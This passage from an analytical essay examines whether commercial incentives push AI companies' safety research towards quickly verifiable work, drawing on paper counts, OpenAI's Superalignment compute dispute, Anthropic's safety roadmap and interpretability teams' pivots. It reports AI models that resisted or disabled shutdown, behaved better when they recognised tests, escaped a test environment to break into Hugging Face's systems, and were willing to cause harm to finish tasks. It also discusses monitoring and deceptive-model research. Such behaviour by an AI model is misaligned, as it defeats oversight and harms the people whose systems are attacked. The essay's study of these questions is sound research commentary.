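They forecast from these incentives that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would probably progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities stepped in. For model organisms, they reasoned partly that a company might not want to produce evidence of deceptive AI because it could lead to new regulation. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong, where one reader pointed out that companies could also have the opposite incentive, because if researchers tried to create a deceptive model and found it difficult, that would be a reason to regulate less.

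### Feedback lag in the 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues sorted the papers by technique, which is a poor guide to feedback lag. The largest category contains work with very short lags and work with very long ones. A company can learn within days whether training on people's ratings has made its chatbot less offensive. The category also includes *debate*, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that debate will let people supervise systems that know more than they do, but nobody can confirm this until such systems exist. Delaney and colleagues note that debate currently does less for a company's reputation because it is too undeveloped to improve existing products.

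The result therefore depends on how one classifies the 31 papers on human feedback. If robustness and safety evaluations count as quick work, 63 percent of the research was quick with all the human feedback papers included and 24 percent without them. Settling this would require reading the papers and recording how long it would take to show that each project had worked.

A simple bias towards quick results does not easily explain why interpretability's share is so large. Researchers can quickly check a small finding by switching off part of a model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. It takes much longer to learn whether such findings add up to a reliable way of catching a deceptive model, and in 2022 few customers would have paid extra for such a method. A company that cared only about next year's sales would probably not have made interpretability its second-largest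 field of published safety research.

Interpretability probably makes up a smaller share of the companies' work than of their published research, though. Delaney and colleagues observe that publishing interpretability research raises relatively few problems, while some robustness research would show attackers how to get around a company's defences. Interpretability teams have also since moved towards work that produces useful results sooner.

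Two of the three neglected areas at the bottom of the table can produce some results quickly. Model organisms are one of the quicker kinds of alignment research, since a team can train a deceptive model and test a detection method on it within weeks, though it takes longer to learn whether the result carries over to deceptiveness that arises by accident. Researchers can also watch hundreds of AI agents interact in a simulation overnight, although the effects of millions of agents on an economy would take years to appear. Only safety by design clearly fits the theory that companies avoid long waits, because formal proofs are a long way from covering anything as complicated as a modern chatbot. Companies more plausibly neglected the other two areas because that work did little to improve a product.

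### What the first count missed

Delaney and colleagues had already corrected the dataset once, in September 2024, after faulty code left out some relevant papers. In the discussion that Stein-Perlman started, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the dataset still missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broad definition of the field, and two blog posts that he considered as substantial as Anthropic posts the study had counted.

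Oscar Delaney replied that the search included a paper if it was on a preprint server with certain keywords in its title, or if the company's own website linked to it. Most of Conmy's examples met neither condition. The Anthropic posts counted because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Delaney declined to add the missing items because correcting one field at one company would have made the comparison between companies less consistent.

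Adding Conmy's five papers would raise interpretability from 24 to 28 percent of the total, and adding the blog posts too would raise it to 30 percent. That would strengthen the case against a simple bias. But nobody checked the other categories for omissions, and their gaps may be just as large. With only 80 papers in total, a few omissions also matter a great deal to the small categories, as three missed papers on model organisms would have quadrupled the count for that category.

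Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, objected to counting papers at all, and Stein-Perlman called the method crude because it ignores how good the papers are. A paper may take three people a month or thirty people a year. Staff or spending would be a better measure of what companies invest in, but companies rarely publish those figures by research area.

### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues made a wider count, which includes research on products already in use that Delaney and colleagues excluded. It adds Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and runs from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. These made up about 15 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', so a general reluctance to do safety work doesn't explain any gaps in the companies'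 research.

Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to identify the safety papers and sort them into eight types. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Company research was moving towards alignment and testing before release. Only universities were still producing work on ethics and bias, which covers whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others.

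A separate keyword search of titles and abstracts found that high-stakes topics in deployed AI made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The topics included persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance, copyright, coding errors and *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The search would miss papers that used other words, and 92 papers had no abstract. But both percentages are so low that, even with a moderate error, these topics would still be a small share of the papers in each group.

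Many of these neglected topics are quickly verifiable. A team can measure in a day how often a model invents legal cases or reproduces passages from a copyrighted novel, so a reluctance to wait for evidence can't explain why companies would publish little about them. Strauss and colleagues prefer the explanation that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. This fits better, since nearly 30 copyright lawsuits were under way against AI developers. Companies may also study these problems intensively and keep the results to themselves, since they have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations.

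Universities neglected these topics almost as much as companies did, so there is little difference for either explanation to account for. In cancer research, too, public funders shared most of the companies' preference for quick projects. Academics have no product to protect, but they depend on companies for records of how people use AI, so the companies' secrecy may explain some of the academics' neglect. A fairer test would compare topics that don't need these records. For example, anyone with access to a chatbot can run experiments on copyright. If universities published much more than companies on that topic, self-protection would look like the better explanation.

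### How the 2024 forecast has aged

Both counts are out of date, since the first ended in July 2024 and the second in March 2025. The leading companies' models were far less capable then, and companies have since changed what they work on.

For model organisms, the forecast was too pessimistic, at least about Anthropic. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. By 2026 the company had made such exercises part of its public safety plans, promising to check its methods for assessing alignment through "testing exercises with intentionally misaligned models" by October 2026. When the deadline came, Anthropic reported that it had done this and published the findings, though less extensively than it had intended.

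The change probably happened because the research became useful. In 2022, deceptive models were mostly hypothetical. A company that has to decide whether its newest model is hiding something needs to know whether its detection methods work, and it can test them on a model with a known flaw. The three incentives that Delaney and colleagues listed were sensible, but incentives change as AI does, and in this case they changed within a year.

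Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, yet they left this area out of their forecast of neglect, and a reader on LessWrong asked why. Events have since supported their decision to leave it out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which is meant to catch a model that works against its developer. OpenAI said stronger safeguards were needed because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability.

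The record is less clear on the other two areas, safety by design and harm from AI systems interacting with one another. None of the goals with target dates that Anthropic has published concerns either area. The company does now measure how well it oversees its own AI agents, partly because those agents hand dozens of tasks to further agents, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. This is a multi-agent problem within one company's systems, but much of the worry about multi-agent safety concerns interactions between agents from different companies. Judging the forecast properly would require a new count using the 2024 categories.

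### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Training and testing large models requires specialised chips, which are expensive and scarce, so a research team's share of computing power (*compute*) is a rough guide to its standing in the company. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to learn how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. No such system existed, so evidence that the team's methods worked would be very slow to come. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

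Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got anything close to that share. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its total use was far below the promised amount. Managers also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly compute budget reviews. The team did produce research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

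OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year after announcing it, just after both its leaders resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was so vague that OpenAI could fall short of it without clearly breaking it. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each, or a percent or two for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have proved a breach before the fourth year. The promise was also based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had ten times as much by the fourth year, 5 percent of the 2023 amount would have been only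 half a percent of its compute at that point.

OpenAI later said that it was keeping the commitment and that it covered safety work across the whole company. The announcement had made a different promise. If any safety work counts, a company can meet its target by testing its next product while devoting nothing to systems that don't exist yet.

This is the clearest known case of a leading AI company withholding resources from slow research that it had publicly agreed to support, and quarterly budget reviews are a plausible cause. Each quarter, a team whose results might come in four years had to compete with teams preparing launches. Commercial pressure was not the only factor, however. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody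 with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had begun earlier. All of them spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in public. They wrote that safety work needs "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn understood them to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and put less effort into theoretical ways of making later, more powerful models safe. They came close to openly stating the preference that critics suspect. Their view is also a respectable one about how to do research, because engineers learn faster from experiments that can quickly prove them wrong, and theories about systems that nobody has built are easy to get wrong. Altman and Brockman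 presented it as a scientific judgement and did not mention investors.

By August 2026, OpenAI was prepared to spend heavily on a different kind of safety work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training while it strengthened its safeguards, and that new monitoring added about a fifth to its compute costs. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence, since the two percentages measure different things. Still, this spending suggests that OpenAI's difficulty in 2023 wasn't simply an unwillingness to fund safety work. One possible explanation is that monitoring gives faster feedback, since a monitor can raise an alarm on the day it is switched on. But the danger was also much easier to see in 2026, and that may explain more of the difference than the feedback lag does.

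### Six percent of research compute at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for its use of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and that research driven by AI took about 12 percent.

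The six percent figure is difficult to interpret, though it may sound low for a company whose stated purpose is responsible development. It covers one week at one company. It leaves out the compute that serves customers, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent, which referred to all the compute OpenAI had secured. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that Anthropic would expect the numbers to shift if AI companies agreed to slow down together. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor the numbers from inside the company.

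The line between safety research and other research is also unclear. Training on human feedback would count as safety work for some purposes and as product improvement for others. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw a line that could be used to limit the compute companies spend on making AI more powerful. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They also wanted a definition that would hold up if companies relabelled their work to escape the limit, so in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than count capabilities research as harmless. A company that publishes its own safety share has an incentive to do the opposite and count doubtful work as safety.

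Even a precise figure for safety's share of compute would be a poor measure of work on risks whose evidence emerges slowly. Following a thousand chatbot users for two years takes survey staff and payments to participants but very little compute, while retraining a model to refuse more dangerous requests may take a lot. If Anthropic doubled its spending on long studies of users, its safety share of compute would barely change. Anthropic chose compute for a sensible reason, since it wants a measure of the pace of development that outsiders can verify. But outsiders would learn more about the effect of feedback lag from the number of staff on projects that will last beyond the next two model releases.

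### Goals with dates

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Version 3.0, released in February 2026, added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Most goals have a target date, and Anthropic reports whether it has met them. Anthropic intends the roadmap to be a "forcing function" that gets departments to coordinate. In October 2026, the list had five dated goals.

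| Goal | Target date | What counts as finishing | What would show that it reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many improvements to the company's own security | 1 July 2027 | A strong majority of the listed improvements are in place | Years without theft or sabotage despite serious attempts |
| Automatic investigation of attackers who misuse the models | 1 January 2027 | The system investigates well with little or no human help | Less successful misuse, including misuse that would have gone unnoticed |
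| Central records of AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | The records are comprehensive and AI checks them for threats | Success against a real insider, or a model that tries to hide |
| Proposal on evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Publication | Governments adopt it, and evaluators find problems that companies missed |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Publication, or an explanation of why not | Governments adopt it, and development goes better as a result |

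Anthropic can finish all five goals without any of the evidence in the last column. That is normal for a project plan, and several of the goals address risks that are slow to produce evidence. For example, nobody can tell quickly whether a company is secure against the best-equipped governments, because their attacks are rare and successful ones may stay hidden. The roadmap addresses such risks by turning them into tasks with end dates, the latest of which was about eight months away.

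This approach can work well. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and in October 2026 it completed a goal of building an automated attacker that would do better than all of them together. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the humans had taken weeks or months. This is a clear gain for safety, and it also makes quick testing quicker. Automation doesn't comparably speed up a study of what two years of chatbot use does to people, so quick work keeps getting easier relative to slow work.

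Anthropic's alignment goal was to check its training data systematically, by 1 October 2026, against its "constitution", the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It also planned to assess regularly whether the models followed that document. It carried out much of this, and it now reports interpretability findings in the documents that accompany its new models. But in October it retired the goal to think further about which goals are most effective for alignment, and replaced it with only a promise to keep the published constitution current.

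One of the discontinued activities was the check on training data. Anthropic had run it on a representative sample and found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped running it routinely. A later repeat had the same result. Dropping the check makes sense if it was meant to find common problems, but less so if it was meant to guard against a rare one, which a sample can easily miss.

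Alignment, the area where evidence is hardest to get, is thus the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts roughly this, because a deadline rewards work that people can recognise as finished. The lack of a date doesn't mean that Anthropic has stopped the work. The company also took a data retention project off the list, saying that other internal processes would drive it forward and that a public date would add little.

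The roadmap's most openly long-term goals were its "moonshots", two unconventional security projects. One was to do Anthropic's key work on isolated networks, and the other was to verify that a model's outputs come from the intended model. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on a broader list of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. By then it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes for both projects and considered the first phase broadly achieved, though it had put less into physical security than the isolated networks would need.

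The delay is a small, well-documented example of near-term work displacing longer-term work. Anthropic's stated reason was that its systems might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is right, a security project that matures in 2030 would come too late.

No goal on the list concerns how AI affects its users over the years or how it affects an economy. This is partly because the roadmap supports a policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also removes some details from the public version to protect its secrets, and gives the full version only to its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

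### Research on users and society

Companies do study how AI affects people, but mostly outside these safety plans. Anthropic has set up an institute for this purpose and lists the institute's four research areas as the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI in AI research. Anthropic says the people who have joined its economics work include Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Recruiting an economist who studies how AI could transform economic activity suggests that Anthropic does not avoid every question with a distant answer.

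Universities can't match the scale of some of this research. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions a survey of 81,000 users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated that the value of a typical task, based on the pay for similar freelance jobs, rose by about a quarter.

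Neither project was designed to detect slow harm. The survey asked people about their hopes, which a company can learn in one round of questions. The programming study covered seven months but averaged fewer than two sessions per person, which is enough to track how the mix of work changes but far too little to follow individual programmers over time. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so Anthropic would have enough usage to study whether they lose skills or enjoy their work less. It chose to measure outcomes that are also good for business, since customers like to hear that a product is becoming more valuable.

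OpenAI also does some work that deals more directly with harm. It took part in the four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, and the results were unfavorable to its product. Its *Safety* news page also lists new protections for teenagers, announced in October 2026.

Strauss and colleagues point to another limit of Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations. At the time of their study, it covered only people who used Anthropic's own app. It excluded businesses that built the model into their products, and those businesses' customers may not know which company's model they are talking to. Slow harm among these customers would be even harder to find, because the AI company doesn't know who they are and the business that does has no research team.

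## Is commercial pressure the cause, or are there better explanations?

Counts of published papers show which topics companies neglect, but not why. Researchers have explained their reasons for two recent decisions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. If commercial time horizons matter anywhere, they should matter in this field, because a complete account of how a model works could take many years, and its usefulness might stay in doubt for most of that time.

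### Google DeepMind's decision

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the DeepMind team's new method. Researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for making AGI go well, such as catching a model that deceives its developers. They then choose a *proxy task*, which they can measure on today's models and which should track progress towards that goal. A proxy task is in effect a surrogate endpoint for research, and the team knows that surrogates can fail. Its example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes down that it is about to lie. The detector would score perfectly on an easy test but miss a model that lies without writing down its intention.

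The team changed its mind mainly because of its work on *sparse autoencoders*. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one concept. For months the team worked to make the rewritten version match the original more closely, but nobody knew how close it needed to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024.

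He learned more when the team tried to use the dictionaries. The researchers had predicted that a detector built from dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The dictionaries were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

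The team's favourite example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between test-like and ordinary prompts, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues think it unlikely, but possible, that the subtracted signal included something related to misbehaviour, in which case the method itself produced some of the 8 percent.

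The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if it sees no promising results. Nanda and colleagues deny that they are trying to prove themselves useful to Google. They say they have a lot of autonomy, and that people outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had already argued for much the same approach. Employees would probably deny commercial pressure either way, so their denial is weak evidence. Support from people Google doesn't pay is stronger evidence.

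### Anthropic's decision

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team as an attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think.

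Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary language is going better. Anthropic already uses these translations to help monitor its working systems, though the team says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

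*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

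Both teams have changed how long they will work without some sign of progress, but neither has moved entirely to quickly verifiable properties. A two-week check shows whether a line of research is promising, not whether a future model is safe, and 18 months is longer than most models stay on the market. Both teams also still work on deception, a risk for which evidence is among the slowest to appear.

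### What each explanation predicts

Commercial pressure could explain these decisions, but so could at least four other causes. Depending on the cause, we would expect different people to choose quick work and different changes to lead them back to slow work.

| Explanation | Who should choose quick work | What should bring slow work back |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Companies, more than other employers whose staff have the same beliefs about AI progress | Patient money, or customers who pay for long-term safety |
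| Very powerful AI is near | Anyone who expects it soon, whoever employs them | Signs that progress is slower than expected |
| Research without feedback goes astray | Anyone who has seen it happen | Intermediate tests that keep a long project on course |
| Few slow projects look workable | Everyone in the field | A method that makes the long-term goal look reachable |
| Incidents need attention | Whoever has to deal with them | A quiet period, or enough staff for both |

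Researchers who believe powerful AI is near can prefer quick projects even more strongly than an impatient company does. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that very powerful AI will arrive, and that safety research finished after that is worthless. A one-year project then keeps 80 percent of its value and a seven-year project keeps 21 percent. For the impatient company in the earlier example, which demanded a return of about 17 percent a year, the figures are 85 and 33 percent. If the researcher's belief is right, a public planner would share the preference for quick projects, and there is no distortion.

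In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bet that interpretability would become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced AI within five to ten years. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the research would be three to nine years late. Amodei responded by asking for more interpretability research, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. So believing that time is short can lead people to try to finish a long research agenda sooner instead of abandoning it.

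Beliefs and commercial interests are hard to separate. A company that tells investors its technology will soon transform the economy has a reason to believe this, and it tends to attract staff who believe it too. Comparing companies with non-profits whose researchers hold the same beliefs would therefore miss any effect that profit has on safety work by influencing what researchers believe.

### What the dates and the research record suggest

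Incidents can't explain DeepMind's decision, because the most serious ones happened in mid-2026, at least six months after the team announced its change. They fit Anthropic's decision better, but Lindsey dates that change to the past year as a whole, so the incidents probably sped up a change that had already begun. Anthropic's change probably also began before its shares went on sale in November 2026, though a company preparing to list may already face pressure from future shareholders. DeepMind's parent company had been listed for two decades, so a change of ownership can't explain DeepMind's decision, but growing competition might.

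Both teams also say full understanding turned out to be very hard. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, they had found about 3 percent at most. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda went further than the DeepMind post and said the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. Wiblin reports that Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

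Other researchers disagree, including some at companies. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao, who works at OpenAI, argues for continuing to aim at full understanding. He points to progress in finding simple circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that carry out one task, and in checking that they explain the model's behaviour. He also says that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what has gone wrong. Commercial pressure is surely no weaker at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind, so the presence of this research there suggests that such pressure alone doesn't determine whether researchers aim at full understanding.

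Research at the start-up Goodfire comes close to testing the idea that slow work lacked promising methods. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an influential old image-recognition network had a clear meaning, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the network's design. With later, ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He offers this explanation as a working hypothesis and extends it to much larger language models.

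Commercial interest followed quickly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Discussions don't commit any money, and OpenAI may have wanted the staff or the tools more than the theory. Still, we would expect this interest if companies had neglected the long-term goal because it looked out of reach, but not if they avoided it simply because it is long-term.

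For DeepMind, the best explanation seems to be disappointment with the old methods and a wish for feedback. Lindsey's account adds urgency as a reason. Commercial pressure could still have influenced which quick problems each team chose, since monitors and explanations of bad behaviour are useful to a company that sells AI. But ambitious interpretability has commercial uses too. Amodei hoped to sell it to industries that must explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law can rule out a system that nobody can explain.

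### For and against fast feedback

The sparse autoencoder work suggests why a researcher with no interest in profit might insist on early tests. The team was improving a number but couldn't tell whether the improvement mattered. Quick checks can also save a team from starting a larger project than it needs. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after users asked it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown did, it always complied. That explanation doesn't cover every model, because Palisade Research, an AI safety group, later found that some of OpenAI's programming models still resisted occasionally.

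The objection to fast feedback is that good ideas may look unpromising for a long time. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories and consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that their approach may miss some breakthroughs, and disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research to keep. But they think the field already has too much open-ended research because many researchers find it more attractive.

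The disagreement depends largely on how often a good research direction shows early promise. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and six months of work always reveals which. A team that gives each direction six months tries two a year and finds 0.2 good ones on average. A team that gives each direction two weeks tries 26, of which 2.6 are good. If half of those show promise within two weeks, the team finds 1.3 a year. The faster team does worse only if fewer than about one good direction in thirteen shows early promise. This example ignores the time needed to follow up a promising start. But if the slow-starting directions are also the most valuable, as they may be in basic science, the patient team could produce more value even if early promise is much more common than that.

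In a sharper version of the objection, researchers choose problems because the results are easy to measure. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, tells the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He had hoped that alignment research would settle on shared methods and move much faster, but he says that hope is basically dead. People who share his view think that researchers flinch from the hardest problems, find reasons to think the easier ones matter, and find new reasons when someone refutes the old ones.

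Critics reply that if so much research were hopeless, Wentworth should be able to convince the people doing it, and he mostly can't. His side can blame that failure on the same flinching, but then almost nothing could count against the theory. The streetlight joke also assumes that the man knows he dropped his keys in the park. Nobody knows which line of research will make advanced AI safe, and people who search in the dark may pass the keys without noticing. Nanda and colleagues suggest a useful test for any proxy task, and by that test researchers are under the streetlight if success wouldn't make them believe they had made progress on the real goal.

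The team's own experience shows that an ambitious goal does not stop measurement from narrowing research. While working on sparse autoencoders, the team was pursuing complete understanding, yet it spent months improving a score of doubtful value. This happened before anyone proposed making the research more practical.

Other critics worry about what the pragmatic approach will leave out. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that full understanding could provide guarantees, such as proof that a model reports its beliefs honestly, and asks what comparable benefit the pragmatic approach offers. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who study a model's internal workings will have to compete on test scores with cheaper methods that ignore them, and that projects will survive by winning that competition, whether or not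 they improve anyone's understanding of the model. It also criticises the translation of internal activity into text, because the translating model can describe thoughts that the original never had, even when the method scores well on reconstructing the activity.

*What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic alignment" research helped the three leading AI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. Training on human feedback, which made chatbots more useful, is an obvious example. In that account, researchers who already preferred quick results produced something that companies could sell, which reverses the usual story that commercial pressure pushed safety research towards quick results. The two accounts could both be true, since a company that profits from one kind of research will probably pay for more of it.

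### Do researchers without shareholders choose slower work?

If profit is the main cause, non-profits, universities and government institutes should do more safety work that takes a long time to verify than companies do. Nobody has tested this by comparing researchers with similar beliefs about AI timelines, so the evidence is a handful of cases.

Some of the slowest work has happened outside companies. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older critique of the field, describes his work there as an attempt to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also a non-profit, spent years on the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents. These projects had no prospect of helping next year's product. But people may leave companies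 because they want to do such work, so Christiano's move is only slight evidence about what OpenAI would have allowed.

Non-profits have also been sceptical of slow work, or have dropped it. A commenter on Wentworth's post says that MIRI "essentially declared defeat" on its theoretical research, and that this discouraged others from trying. ARC also worked on safety evaluations, which give results much sooner. Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, has written that he spends most of his time on measures that AI companies could adopt on a low safety budget. He has no product to sell, but he needs companies to adopt his ideas for them to have an effect, so commercial pressure can influence what non-profits study even when it doesn't affect their funding.

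Government work looks similar. UK AISI's main findings this year come from tests of existing models, including the replays of the Mythos 5 attacks and the work on monitoring. An institute that advises ministers about new models has its own reasons to want answers before the next release, and it probably has to show results before the next budget.

Comparing companies with universities doesn't isolate the effect of commercial pressure either. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a university researcher, says that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, who study systems that nobody designed. But academics also need regular publications, and doctoral students have to finish a thesis within a few years. In the paper counts by Strauss and colleagues, universities neglected high-stakes uses of AI almost as much as companies did. In cancer research, public funders'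 preference for quick trials was about two-thirds as strong as companies'.

These cases fit the view that most researchers prefer quickly verifiable work and that commercial pressure moderately strengthens this preference. They are evidence against the idea that removing shareholders would eliminate it. A better test would be to ask researchers at each kind of employer when they expect very powerful AI, record how long their projects will take to show whether they worked, and compare people with similar expectations across employers. Researchers who change employers would be especially informative, provided the survey asked why they moved.

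### Safety spending after incidents

In July 2026, AI agents working on a hacking benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Few long-term projects can offer a company such a concrete benefit.

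According to one argument circulating among safety researchers and their funders, a company pays for safety work until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. Suppose the company reaches that point at $100 million a year of monitoring research. If a charity does $10 million of the same research and publishes it, the company needs to spend only $90 million, and the total stays the same. If the charity instead spends its $10 million on a ten-year study that the company would never fund, the total rises by $10 million.

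The second part of the argument is that safety work that prevents small, visible failures also removes warnings that would have raised spending. Incidents make companies, governments and the public take the danger more seriously and do more about it. In the long run, preventing incidents may just replace effort that they would have prompted anyway.

Companies did respond to incidents in this way. Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and UK AISI reported a fourth. Within weeks, Anthropic announced changes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside testers. It also identifies two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Most of this work produces results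 quickly, but the company also published early research on how such faults arise.

This suggests that commercial money goes to problems with visible failures more than to problems that can be checked quickly. A risk that is slow to produce evidence attracts little money because it causes no incident that anyone can trace to a company. A quickly verifiable property may also be neglected if its failures embarrass nobody, as sycophancy was before the GPT-4o update.

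The equilibrium argument probably exaggerates how fully outside work replaces a company's own. Charities may find problems that the company's staff would have missed, and the company may already be unable to hire as many good researchers as it wants. Some founders and staff also care about safety for its own sake. The point about warning signs has the troubling implication that preventing an incident is partly a loss. It also fails in the worst case, because if a future AI system can take control of its surroundings, the first visible failure may come too late for anyone to increase safety budgets.

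### When AI systems do the research

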